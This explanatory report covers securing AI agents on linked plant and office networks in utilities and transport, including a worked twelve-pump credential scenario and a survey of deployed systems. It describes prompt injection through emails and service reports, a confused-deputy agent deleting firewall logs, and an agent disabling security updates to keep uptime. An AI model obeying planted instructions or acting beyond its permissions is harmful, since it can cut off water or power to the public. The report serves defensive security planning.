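# Securing AI agents that control physical infrastructure in energy, water and transport

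## Plant controls, office networks and AI agents

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the signals of a railway. Information technology (IT) means the computers and networks that handle business data, such as email, billing and personnel records. Plant systems once ran in isolation from office networks, but operators have since linked the two. Companies are now giving accounts on these linked networks to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. The security of such an agent depends largely on what its account can reach. A mistake can do more harm in a plant than in an office because plant equipment moves water, current or vehicles.

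The standard American reference on securing plant controls is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. NIST has begun to revise the guide, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

### One reading and one command

A pumping station might lift drinking water into a hilltop tank that supplies a town. A sensor in the tank measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves, motors or breakers. The PLC holds a target depth, called a set point, such as four metres. It starts the pump when the water drops too far below the set point and stops it when the water returns to that level. The sensor, controller and pump form a control loop, which runs day and night even when nobody is watching.

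The tank may be a long drive from the nearest employee, so the utility also runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that lets operators monitor and control a plant remotely. A server in the control centre requests the latest reading from the PLC at a fixed interval, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples. The reading appears on the operator's screen and is stored in a historian, a database of past readings. From there it goes to the business network, where office staff use it to plan maintenance or estimate the electricity bill.

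Commands travel in the opposite direction. For example, an operator who expects a hot weekend and wants a fuller tank enters a new target level of 4.5 metres. The SCADA server sends this set point to the PLC, which starts the pump because the water is below the target. Some minutes later, the sensor reports a rising level through the same chain that carried the command. The operator therefore relies on that chain to know whether the command worked. NIST's list of possible incidents at a plant includes false information on the operator's screen, which can hide an intruder's changes or lead a careful operator to take the wrong action.

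Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site into layers. Theodore Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University developed it in the 1990s. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other American agencies and partners in six other countries.

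| Purdue level | What sits there | In the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices that touch the physical process | Level sensor, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process | SCADA server, operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | Historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Maintenance planning, billing, email |

The reading moved up from level 0 to level 4, while the operator's command started at level 2 and moved down. Real sites don't always follow these layers. NIST notes that owners sometimes replace old sensors and controllers with models that can connect directly to the internet. A sensor connected this way bypasses every layer above it.

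A safety system is equipment independent of this chain that brings a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, regardless of what the normal controls are doing. At the pumping station it might be a pressure switch with its own wire to the motor, which cuts the power before a pipe bursts even if the PLC is still commanding the pump to run. The protection depends on that independence. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the control system, but NIST reports that some modern designs let the two communicate, and some vendors put both functions in one device.

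### How a plant differs from an office

In office computing, the priority is keeping data secret and correct, and staff can restart a server that malfunctions. In a plant, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process next, and it ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality. It writes, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Locking out a user after five wrong passwords is sensible for a payroll system, but in a control room it could shut out an operator during an emergency.

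Plant components also stay in service much longer than office components, typically 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five. A PLC can easily still be in use after its manufacturer stops issuing updates for it. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners advise operators to treat obsolete products as untrusted, including current software that runs on an obsolete operating system. Operators often cannot afford to replace everything at once, and many old devices lack the memory or computing power to run modern protections.

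According to NIST, many of the protocols plant devices use to communicate have no authentication "at any level". A PLC using such a protocol will accept a new set point from any sender if the message is correctly formatted. Most of these protocols also have no built-in way to detect whether a message was altered in transit. In such a plant, network access to a device therefore almost amounts to permission to command it, regardless of who is authorised. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to a February 2026 CISA report quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Owners have been slow to adopt them, partly because encryption adds delay that time-critical devices may not tolerate, and any software change needs long testing first.

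Testing is also why owners cannot install a security fix on the day it comes out. Both the vendor and the plant have to test it, and the plant may have to schedule a shutdown days or weeks ahead. Two cases in NIST's guide show why engineers are cautious. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008, someone updated the software on one Windows computer, and when the computer restarted it reset data on the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in the plant's cooling water and forced a 48-hour shutdown. At NASA, a security patch and the restart it required stopped a large engineering oven and interfered with its alarm. The fire that followed destroyed spacecraft hardware, and nobody discovered it for three and a half hours.

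Routine office IT work can damage equipment or interrupt service when it reaches a plant's control systems. NIST describes a simple scan for connected devices, which office technicians run all the time, that caused a nine-foot robotic arm to wake from standby and swing through 180 degrees. A similar scan at a chip factory ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. A consulting firm testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the part connected to SCADA and froze the SCADA system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. An AI agent that treats a plant network like an office network can cause the same kinds of accidents, and faster.

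Plant traffic is repetitive, which gives defenders one advantage. The same server requests the same readings from the same controllers all day, so a message from an unfamiliar machine stands out more than it would on an office network.

### Why operators joined the two

Operators used to keep plant networks separate from office networks, and their reasons for connecting them still hold. Pumping stations and substations are spread over large areas, and remote maintenance saves technicians the drive. Readings sent to the business network let analysts spot a pump that is about to fail. Often only one vendor can service a given machine, and that vendor wants to log in from its own premises. Standard computers and network equipment have also been replacing more expensive special-purpose hardware, which makes plant networks technically similar to office networks and so easier to connect to them.

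This joining is called IT-OT convergence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, introduces CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) by describing systems that were once isolated or manually operated as "increasingly interconnected, digitally monitored, and remotely controlled".

Connecting plant and office networks creates dependencies as well as entry points. Some control networks rely on the office network for basic services, such as the directory that translates computer names into network addresses, so an office outage can affect the plant even without an attack. NCSC wants operators to consider this risk, including whether staff could run the plant by hand, before they approve a new connection. Many connections were made before any such review. NIST observes that plant networks have often grown one business request at a time, leaving gaps that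 can serve as back doors.

### What still keeps them apart

Sites that still separate their plant and office networks do so mainly with firewalls, which allow or block traffic between networks according to a list of rules. For sites that follow the Purdue model, NIST recommends rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot communicate directly with a PLC at level 1. It also recommends rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic, though practice varies a good deal.

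Many operators add an intermediate zone, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between the plant and office networks. Neither network connects straight through it to the other. NCSC recommends that the plant copy its historian to a second historian in the DMZ, where office staff can query the copy. A vendor servicing the pump connects to a gateway in the DMZ, which checks the vendor's identity and relays the session while the operator monitors it.

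One-way data transfer through a data diode is stricter still. A diode is hardware that physically can carry data in only one direction, so no misconfiguration can open a return path. Readings from the pumping station could reach the office through a diode, but nobody in the office could send the pump anything. This works well for data analysis but rules out remote maintenance, which needs a path for commands. A utility that wants its vendor to repair the PLC remotely has to keep a two-way connection and guard it.

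Boundaries of this sort also do little once someone is inside. NIST points out that conventional networks tend to give broad access to users who have passed the perimeter, and a firewall between two zones does not stop movement within either. NIST therefore recommends that people who work on both sides have separate accounts for each, so that a stolen office password does not give access to plant systems.

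### What makes a program an agent

Plants have let machines act unattended for decades. The programmable logic controller (PLC) in a pumping station, for example, runs fixed rules that an engineer wrote, often in a notation called ladder logic. Other engineers can read those rules, and the same sensor reading produces the same action each time.

Predictive machine learning is a more recent addition. The program learns patterns from past data and estimates what comes next, rather than following rules an engineer wrote. CISA describes a hypothetical model that monitors an industrial generator and is meant to warn of a failure 30 days ahead. If the model is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. Some modern controllers also run small predictive models, for instance to flag abnormal readings. Generally, the model outputs only a number or an alert, and engineers have decided in advance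 what that output can affect.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four other countries, describes the parts of an AI agent. A model, usually a large language model, interprets the situation and selects the next step. Tools are the software connections through which the agent acts, such as by querying a database, sending an email or filing a work order. Memory holds what the agent has done and learned. Permissions determine which of its attempted actions succeed. A chatbot without tools produces text and leaves a person to act on it.

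A manager at the water utility might tell an agent to lower the cost of pumping. The agent reads data from the historian, compares hourly electricity prices and drafts a new pumping schedule. If its permissions allow, it then sends the schedule to SCADA. Nobody wrote rules for these steps, and the agent might take different ones tomorrow because developers usually build some randomness into language models. An agent can also carry out an instruction in a harmful way. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is supposed to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. CISA and its partners expect language models to be used mainly at the business levels of the Purdue model, but an agent's actual level depends on which systems it is connected to.

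### Credentials, scope and two ways to misuse an agent

Those connections depend on credentials, which are passwords, keys, tokens or certificates that prove an identity to a system and so unlock that identity's permissions. The card that opens the pumping station's gate is a credential. An agent typically presents a secret key or token, a string of characters that works like a password. A credential's scope is the set of systems and actions it permits. For example, the card's scope might include the gate and the pump hall but not the chemical store.

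Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. A contractor servicing a pump, for example, gets access only to the gate and the pump hall. A credential that permits more than its holder's task needs is mis-scoped. ASD's ACSC gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the data of the person who asked, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Write access is permission to change a system rather than read from it, such as setting a plant's water level rather than viewing it.

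How long access lasts matters as well as how broad it is. Standing access is always open, like a vendor's remote connection that stays live all year for two service visits. NCSC recommends opening such a connection only when someone needs it and disabling it afterwards. Plant staff also sometimes share one login, so the records show that the login changed a setting but not who made the change.

An agent with a broad credential can do damage even if nobody steals the credential. It can become a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. In an example from ASD's ACSC, a company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches on every machine. An insider outside the privileged IT group tells the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow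 it, even though the insider's do not.

An outsider can attack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads so that the model follows them. A language model receives its owner's orders and the documents it is working on as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that monitors email and opens a phishing message whose text directs it to download malware; the sender needs no account at the company. At the water utility, the hidden text could be in a contractor's service report that the agent reads before planning the week's maintenance. If the agent's credential covers only the maintenance calendar, the attacker can at worst disrupt the calendar, but a credential that also gives write access to SCADA could let the attacker reach the pump.

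## One over-broad credential in an office and in a waterworks

### The procurement agent

ASD's ACSC and its foreign partners published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. It describes a fictional company that puts an agent in charge of purchasing. The agent approves purchases and corresponds with vendors. To avoid delays, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, the company's other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust whatever it does.

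An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker can use all the agent's permissions through that tool to rewrite contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not. No alarm goes off, because the agent has permission to do these things. The audit log shows a trusted agent changing a contract and paying a vendor, as on any other day, so the company takes longer to notice.

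The damage is money in the wrong accounts and contracts with altered terms. The scenario stops before the clean-up, most of which would be office work. The company would withdraw the agent's credential, compare its contracts with earlier copies and restore the old text. It would ask its bank to recall the payments and go to court over some of those the bank couldn't recover. Part of the loss could be permanent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that transfers of funds can be difficult to reverse and that a disclosure of sensitive data cannot always be undone. Even so, the company can keep trading while its accountants deal with the damage.

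### The same mistake at twelve pumping stations

Now suppose a water utility makes this mistake with an agent that schedules pumps. All the figures here are fictional. The utility has 12 pumping stations, and each one fills a tank that supplies its own district. Each tank can hold 1,200 cubic metres and currently contains 900, and customers draw 150 cubic metres an hour from it. The agent's task is to adjust the schedule at one station, but it has write access to all 12 because the utility found it easier to issue one key for the whole network.

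One night the agent wrongly stops every pump. It may have followed an instruction hidden in a service report or misread its task. The stop command overrides the rule in each station's controller that restarts the pump when the water falls too low. Someone then has to reset each pump by hand, on site.

With nothing flowing in, a tank lasts 900 ÷ 150 = 6 hours. The utility has one repair crew, which needs 45 minutes per station, including the drive. If the crew starts at once, it has 360 minutes and can restore 360 ÷ 45 = 8 stations before the tanks empty. The other four tanks run dry. If nobody notices the fault for 2 hours, the crew has only 240 minutes left, which is enough to restore five stations (240 ÷ 45 = 5.33), and seven tanks run dry.

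| | All 12 stations, crew starts at once | All 12 stations, unnoticed for 2 hours | One station, unnoticed for 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left before tanks empty | 6 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Stations restored in time | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Tanks that run dry | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Last pump running again after | 9 hours | 11 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Water customers go without | 1,125 m³ | about 2,890 m³ | none |

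The delay raises the number of dry tanks from four to seven, but the water that customers go without rises more than two and a half times, because every district still waiting for the crew also waits 2 hours longer.

If the agent's credential covers only one station, the same fault stops one pump. The tank still holds about 490 cubic metres when the crew finishes, and nobody loses water. Staff could overlook the fault for 5 hours and 15 minutes before anyone lost water.

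Six hours is a pessimistic figure for many systems. *Water and Wastewater Systems* (2014), from OCIA, an analysis office in the US Department of Homeland Security, gives the typical capacity of a distribution system's smaller storage tanks as 2 to 5 days. With 2 days of water in every tank, one crew could restore all 12 stations even if the fault went unnoticed for 39 hours. But storage can run short much faster. Richmond, Virginia, which also has 12 pump stations, lost power at its water treatment plant before dawn on 6 January 2025. By about 4:30 that afternoon, storage and pressure had dropped so low that the city told people to boil their water, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025). A construction project had reduced the capacity of one of the city's reservoirs at the time.

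### What sets the size of the harm

The harm from an over-broad credential depends on how many devices it reaches, what the agent may do to each one, how long the fault lasts, and whether anyone can undo the effect.

The harm does not grow in proportion to the number of devices. In the example, an agent that wrongly stopped eight pumps would cause no loss of supply if the crew set out at once, but stopping a ninth would leave a district without water. With a 2-hour delay, the limit drops to five. Some agents have good reason to control several stations. In *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a pair of agents ran seven pumps at two drainage stations in a simulation of a city in eastern China. Over ten real rainstorms, the agents cut flooding and sewer overflow by 69% to 91% compared with the fixed rules the stations use now, partly by starting the pumps before the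 rain arrived. A utility that wants this kind of coordination cannot always limit an agent to one station, but it can work out how many stations its crews could restore by hand in time and keep the agent's reach below that number.

What the agent may do to each device can matter more than the number of devices. Suppose the utility lets the agent change the target level in all 12 tanks, but blocks any target below 60% and gives the agent no stop command. The worst it could then do is let every tank settle at 720 cubic metres, which is still 4.8 hours of supply, with all the pumps working. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For the agent with the 12-station key, that is 12 stopped pumps, or one if an operator had to confirm every stop after the first.

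How long the fault lasts depends on how soon somebody recognises it. As with the procurement agent, the fault is hard to spot because the records show an authorised account doing something it often does. Utilities stop pumps for hours at a time when electricity is expensive. After 2 hours the tanks in the example have gone from 75% to 50% full, which a tired operator could easily take for the normal overnight pattern. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences plant controls because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Wrong readings can lengthen the delay further. At Richmond, the control system gave incorrect data until midnight, some 18 hours after the power cut that began the trouble.

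### Why a backup does not restore the supply

The last factor in the harm is whether anyone can undo it, and this is where the office and the waterworks differ most. An office can restore an altered contract from a backup, because the contract is itself data and the old copy is as good as the original. A water utility can also reload yesterday's pump schedule from a backup, perhaps within minutes, but that won't refill the tanks. Restoring the supply later also won't help a hospital or fire crew that needed water during the outage.

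A damaged machine is no easier to restore. If a fault burns out a pump motor, a backup of the controller's settings is no use until a new motor is in place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA treats backing up critical files and rehearsing the replacement of components as separate parts of recovery. The replacement may take a while to arrive. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on cutting plant systems off from other networks warns that operators will compete for vendors, integrators, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. A region may also have only a few people who can rebuild a large pump, whereas a bank can process many payment recalls on the same day.

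In Richmond, the physical damage far outlasted its cause, an equipment failure that involved no attacker or AI agent. The treatment plant lost power for about 80 minutes, and the switch that should have brought in the backup supply failed. Water kept flowing through the filters by gravity and soon flooded the underground equipment rooms. The batteries meant to close the valves also failed. Engineers from the Virginia Department of Health found that the utility had neither tested this safeguard nor put the batteries on its maintenance schedule.

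Water service therefore did not resume when the power came back. The plant resumed partial production on 8 January and normal production on 9 January. The city then had to flush and disinfect the lines and test the water, and it lifted the boil-water advisory on 11 January, five days after the power cut. City officials put the recovery cost at $5 million, including about $191,000 to rent pumps and other equipment, according to The Richmonder's *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million*.

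The calculations for the 12 stations leave out flushing and testing, so they understate the harm. A district whose tank has run dry may have to wait for both after its pump restarts, which can prolong the disruption by much more than a few hours compared with a district whose tank only nearly empties.

### Operators have over-broad accounts too

Water utilities have long let people hold accounts with far too much access. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reports that inspectors found utilities where all staff shared a single login, and others that had failed to cut off former employees. A shared login that opens every station is no better scoped than the agent's key. A sceptic could argue that water supplies have mostly kept running anyway, but the same alert reports that attackers have disrupted some water systems.

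An agent does change several things, though, most obviously speed. An operator stopping 12 pumps would normally work through them one at a time and might be interrupted before the last. The language models that Tian and colleagues tested each returned a decision in under 50 milliseconds. A faulty control script could stop 12 pumps just as quickly, but engineers can read and test a script before they run it, and it will do the same thing next week.

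OpenAI uses an invoice to show how an employee, conventional software and an agent differ. An employee processing the invoice finds that a subscription is about to lapse, sees that renewing it would be a new commitment, and asks a manager. Conventional software stops because renewal is outside its rules. An agent may treat the renewal as part of the job and try to pay. The vendor and the amount might both be within its limits, so checking them would not stop the payment. A pump agent could go wrong in the same way by issuing 12 stop commands that are each valid on their own.

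Agents also differ from human operators in scale. An operator works one shift and does one thing at a time, whereas a utility can run several agents around the clock. ASD's ACSC warns that organisations sometimes let several agents share one secret key. Whoever steals that key can act as any of them, and the logs may not show which agent caused the trouble.

Agents are also more exposed to planted instructions. A technician who found the words "stop all pumps" in a contractor's service report would probably ring the control room to check, but a language model may simply comply. The drainage agents collect weather warnings from public websites while they control the pumps, so people outside the utility write some of the text that influences their decisions. Tian and colleagues took their warnings from official sites, which an attacker would find harder to tamper with than an email. They found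 that wording matters even without an attacker. When they replaced phrases in the agents' instructions with synonyms, the flood results changed, and even in the steadiest of the four models they varied by 4.8% relative to the average. Operators fall for forged emails too, but the sender usually has to win their trust first, while text that an agent reads can affect its next action directly.

Engineering knowledge also makes a person hesitate. Someone who has run a waterworks for years knows roughly how fast each tank empties and would find an order to stop all 12 pumps alarming, even with a valid work order. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WaterAdmin* that language-model agents should not issue pump commands at all, because they may produce actions that are physically impossible or break operating limits. They instead had the agent read about local events and estimate water demand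 on a five-step scale. A separate program, trained on a hydraulic simulator, then set the pumps.

The best version used 0.85 megawatt-hours of electricity an hour, compared with 30 for the simulator's built-in rules, and held pressure much closer to the target. But it broke the lower pressure limit at a rate of about 15%, against 3% for the rules. The rules performed poorly in the other direction, exceeding the upper limit at a rate of 93%. Still, low pressure led to Richmond's boil-water advisory, and an experienced operator would probably give up some of the energy savings to avoid it.

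People are not always cautious either. The engineers who investigated Richmond concluded that staff had worked around the flooding risk for decades, until the workarounds became part of the plant's culture. Utilities should therefore narrow people's accounts too, as the sceptic says, but that doesn't make it safe for an agent to inherit them. An account that did no harm in 20 years may have been safe only because its operator never did anything strange with it, and the agent has no such record.

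### What safety systems and manual operation still prevent

Even when an agent's credential is too broad, an independent safety system, such as a pumping station's pressure switch, still works as long as the credential does not reach it. Such a system can prevent some of the harm that takes longest to recover from, such as a wrecked pump or an injured worker.

The switch would do nothing for the 12 districts, however. The safe state for a pump is usually off, and every pump in the example is already off, so nothing would trigger the switch. It also cannot restart a pump. The ordinary controls are meant to keep the water flowing, but the agent has overridden them.

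Ordinary automation is therefore the better protection for supply. CISA recommends failsafes that return a process to traditional automation or manual control when the AI fails. In the drainage system described by Tian and colleagues, software checks each proposed action's timing and whether it follows the operating rules. If the action fails the check, the pumps follow an established control strategy. If the utility in the example had left each controller's own level rule in force, the pumps would have restarted as the tanks ran low and nobody would have lost water, even with the 12-station key.

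Manual operation is the last resort, and it saves the five or eight stations. It is limited mostly by crews and time. With a second crew, the utility could rescue all 12 stations if both crews started immediately, but two tanks would still run dry if they started 2 hours late.

Staff also have to know how to run equipment by hand. CISA warns that people who lean on AI may lose that skill, and ordinary automation has already had some of that effect. *Back to Basics* (2022), a presentation by FlaWARN, a mutual-aid network of Florida water utilities, cautions that operators who have used SCADA for a long time may not know what manual operation really is. It suggests bringing older colleagues into drills to show them. When *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity* surveyed how often utilities practise running by hand, 26 of the 61 that answered said at least every quarter, 15 said once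 a year and 20 said "other". Some of them may have been counting days when a control system breakdown forced them to do it.

Sometimes a fault prevents manual control. At Richmond, workers could have stopped the flooding by closing the filter valves by hand, but water was already filling the gallery where the valves were. Someone also had to start the backup generators by hand, and the night shift had no qualified electrical staff.

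## Where AI agents work in energy, water and transport today

The accident at the twelve pumping stations requires an agent that can stop a pump, so it matters how many agents can do this. Most of the AI systems that utilities and transport authorities describe in public cannot control equipment. Those that can are mostly older programs with one narrow job. The publicly reported language-model agents that control equipment are mainly in laboratories and simulations. This account relies on the little that companies choose to disclose.

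### Four grades of access

The word "agent" does not reliably indicate what a system can do. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article on German electricity networks, says the German Energy Agency applies the word to groups of specialised programs that exchange information and follow fixed rules. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security uses it for language-model software that can act on its own. Haufe instead looks at whether a system has access rights only to read data or also to write it.

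Four grades are enough to sort the systems below:

1. The software reads data. It might report that a tank has fallen to 60%.
2. The software advises an operator. It recommends starting the pump, and the operator does so from their own account.
3. The software acts after human approval. It prepares the command and sends it with its own credential once a person confirms.
4. The software acts alone. It starts the pump and perhaps tells someone afterwards.

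The largest change for security is between the second grade and the third. An attacker who takes over an adviser can only mislead the operator, because the adviser has no write access to the pump. From the third grade on, the agent's credential allows it to start the pump, and only the approval step prevents an unwanted start.

A grade also applies to one target at a time. Haufe describes a pilot at a German distribution network operator in which software reads documents for new building work, including scanned site plans. The software requests missing documents without being told to and copies details such as a file's status into the planning records. Staff check the results. A second German agent, from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST, serves the control room, where a mistake could affect the power supply. In its pilots it has a read-only connection and calls analysis tools that programmers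 wrote in advance. The planning software therefore has more write access than the control-room agent, but its mistakes go into planning records.

### Planning offices and control rooms

The best-documented American case is also in planning. Before a new power station, battery or large customer connects to the grid, engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the extra power. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced agents for these studies in September 2026 with the utility Duke Energy. According to the trade magazine T&D World, the agents prepare data and run parts of the study in the simulation software engineers already use. AWS says preparing the data took about two weeks by hand and now takes hours. That is the vendor's own figure for one stage of the work, so it does not show how much sooner anyone gets connected.

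Duke's engineers direct the studies and make all the final decisions, so the agents are at the second grade with respect to the grid. An error could still get through if, for example, an agent enters the wrong capacity for a power line, because the simulation will compute a precise answer from it and an engineer has to notice the mistake. Engineers have time to do so, since projects that started operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process, whereas the tanks in the waterworks example ran dry in six hours.

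In slides for an energy-industry audience, Amazon Web Services (2026) lists similar ready-made agents for maintenance, crew dispatch, rate cases (requests to a regulator to change prices) and grid modelling. Crew dispatch comes closest to controlling equipment, but the agent sends out crews, who operate the switches themselves.

Control rooms are at an earlier stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, announced in July 2026, before it had any results, that it would test AWS tools meant to help grid operators during storms, wildfires and attacks. PNNL (2026) says the tools will combine machine learning with encoded knowledge of how electricity behaves, because language models alone can produce false answers. One possible use is choosing which lines to switch off when a wildfire threatens. PNNL's wider programme on AI for grid operators begins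 in a simulated control room, according to its explanation in May, so a bad recommendation there would not cut off anyone's electricity.

Both efforts feed into the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme to speed up research with AI. For the grid, the programme aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by up to 10%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The first round of awards funds research workflows.

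The grid projects vary widely in how close they come to controlling equipment. The largest with a published budget is a planning tool. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year effort to build a model that can simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours, with partners including National Grid, Con Edison and Alabama Power. The model would show planners what might happen if a new load were connected, but it would not switch any equipment itself. A project at Oklahoma State University aims to use utility data to help operators make decisions faster, and its leader promises that a human will always be in control.

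The University of Utah's *Price Engineering Researchers Among First Class of Genesis Mission Awardees* (2026) describes three agents for managing computing work in data centres, with the electric utility PacifiCorp as a partner. The first estimates what each job costs, the second chooses from a limited set of actions, and the third models possible grid conditions. A coordinating program retrains all three on the outcomes. The agents adjust the customer's load and do not control the power lines. Retraining makes testing harder, because the agents may behave differently after staff have approved them.

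The other is Prometheus, a $60 million project led by Idaho National Laboratory, which covers nuclear reactors from design to operation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* says its workflows will keep a human in the loop. That phrase can describe either the second grade or the third, which differ considerably for a reactor.

### Older software that already acts alone

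Utilities commonly use machine learning to forecast demand and weather and to decide where to trim trees, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Most of these uses involve only reading data or giving advice, but some programs send commands.

The best-known example is in Google's data centres. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff reviewed and entered them. Operators found this too much work. In 2018 DeepMind and Google announced a version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while staying within safety limits.

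The designers built several checks into the system. It estimated its own confidence and discarded actions it was unsure of. It compared each remaining action with limits the operators had written, and a separate local control system checked the action again before carrying it out. Staff could take back control at any time, and if the AI failed, the cooling returned to ordinary rules. Energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% some months later.

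DeepMind then tested the method live at two facilities outside Google with the equipment maker Trane, and reported savings of about 9% and 13% in 2022. These savings were smaller than the earlier ones but still worthwhile. The method stayed narrow, with a fixed menu of settings, a measurable goal and an ordinary controller underneath.

Water has a comparable case in South Bend, Indiana, where old sewers carry rain and sewage in the same pipes and can spill into the river during storms. Since the early 2010s, software has adjusted valves to use spare room in the pipes. Small programs trade the available capacity among themselves, as in a market, and the trades determine how the valves move. The city has credited the system with cutting overflow volume by about 70%. These programs are agents in the German Energy Agency's sense. They act on their own, but they cannot read email, so an attacker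 cannot use an email to give them instructions.

Some AI systems control traffic signals directly, while others only suggest changes to engineers. In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed Surtrac, a scheduling program, at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. It sets the lights based on the traffic it detects and shares its plans with neighbouring junctions. Travel times in the pilot area fell by about a quarter. Surtrac changes the lights without human approval, but a separate device in American signal cabinets forces the lights to flash if two conflicting directions turn green together. Google's Green Light uses driving patterns from Google Maps to suggest new timings, and engineers in cities such as Hamburg and Manchester decide whether to enter them.

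In these cases, before turning the software on, engineers could list every command it was able to send. They cannot do this for a language-model agent with a broad credential, because it can combine its tools in ways nobody planned.

### Language models at the controls of a laboratory

The public evidence on language models that control something directly comes largely from experiments. The drainage agents that Tian and colleagues tested ran only simulated pumps. In a July 2025 experiment that used real equipment on a very small scale, Vyas and Mercangöz set language models two tasks at Imperial College London (*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*).

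The first task was to plan a recovery from a fault. The models received a map of a plant's possible states and the permitted steps between them, and had to find a route back to normal operation. Software checked each route and sent invalid ones back for correction. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five corrections, even on maps with 25 states and 300 steps. Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, did so on only 30% of the largest maps. It often repeated routes it had just been told to avoid. The maps were random and abstract, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle faults in a real plant, where part of the difficulty is working out which state the plant is in.

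The second task was to control two small heaters so that they held a target average temperature while a fan blew on one of them. A model proposed a power level for each heater, and other agents checked whether the proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target and stay within the heaters' limits. Rejected proposals went back for another attempt. The baseline was a PID controller, the standard feedback method in industry, which corrects according to how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

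| | PID controller | GPT-3.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, real heaters | 0.76 degrees | 1.03 degrees | 1.4 |
| Average error, simulated heaters | 0.21 degrees | 0.62 degrees | 2.9 |

Vyas and Mercangöz call the two methods similar in performance, which is fair for the real heaters. In the simulation, where conditions were the same every time, the language model's error was nearly three times the other method's. The newer GPT-4o made smoother adjustments than GPT-3.5, but its error in the simulation was larger, at 0.82 degrees.

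Delay was a problem too. With the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and 73 at worst, although each setting was meant to run for 30 seconds. The heaters kept warming while the model worked, so its readings were out of date by the time it answered. The checking agents then rejected more proposals, which delayed the next answer further. In the simulation, the researchers could pause the heaters while the model worked.

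Some models made mistakes about physics. One gave both heaters equal power although one heater was already hotter. Another ignored the heat that escapes into the room. In one test, a model's temperature forecast was about 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and today's would probably avoid many of these errors. The delay isn't inevitable either, since the models in the drainage study responded almost instantly. Whether 34 seconds matters also depends on the plant. That delay is acceptable when controlling a water tank but too long when responding to a grid disturbance. The longer-lasting findings are about design. A model that relies on a cloud service stops working when the connection fails, so Vyas and Mercangöz's system hands control to a conservative fallback or a person when it receives no valid action in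 time.

They also advise plants to use language-model agents first as "non-critical supervisory advisors" that suggest responses to faults or flag unusual conditions, and to give them authority over a control loop only later. Security agencies in several countries give operators similar advice.

### Where the named systems stand

| System | Kind of software | Grade | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
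| Fraunhofer control-room agent | AI agent with fixed tools | Reads data | Nothing |
| Duke Energy connection studies | AI agents | Advises | Study files |
| PNNL control-room tests | Machine learning with encoded physics | Advises | Nothing on the live grid |
| Green Light traffic signals | Traffic model | Advises | Nothing |
| South Bend sewers | Agents with fixed rules | Acts alone | Sewer valves |
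| Surtrac traffic signals | Scheduling program | Acts alone | Signal timings |
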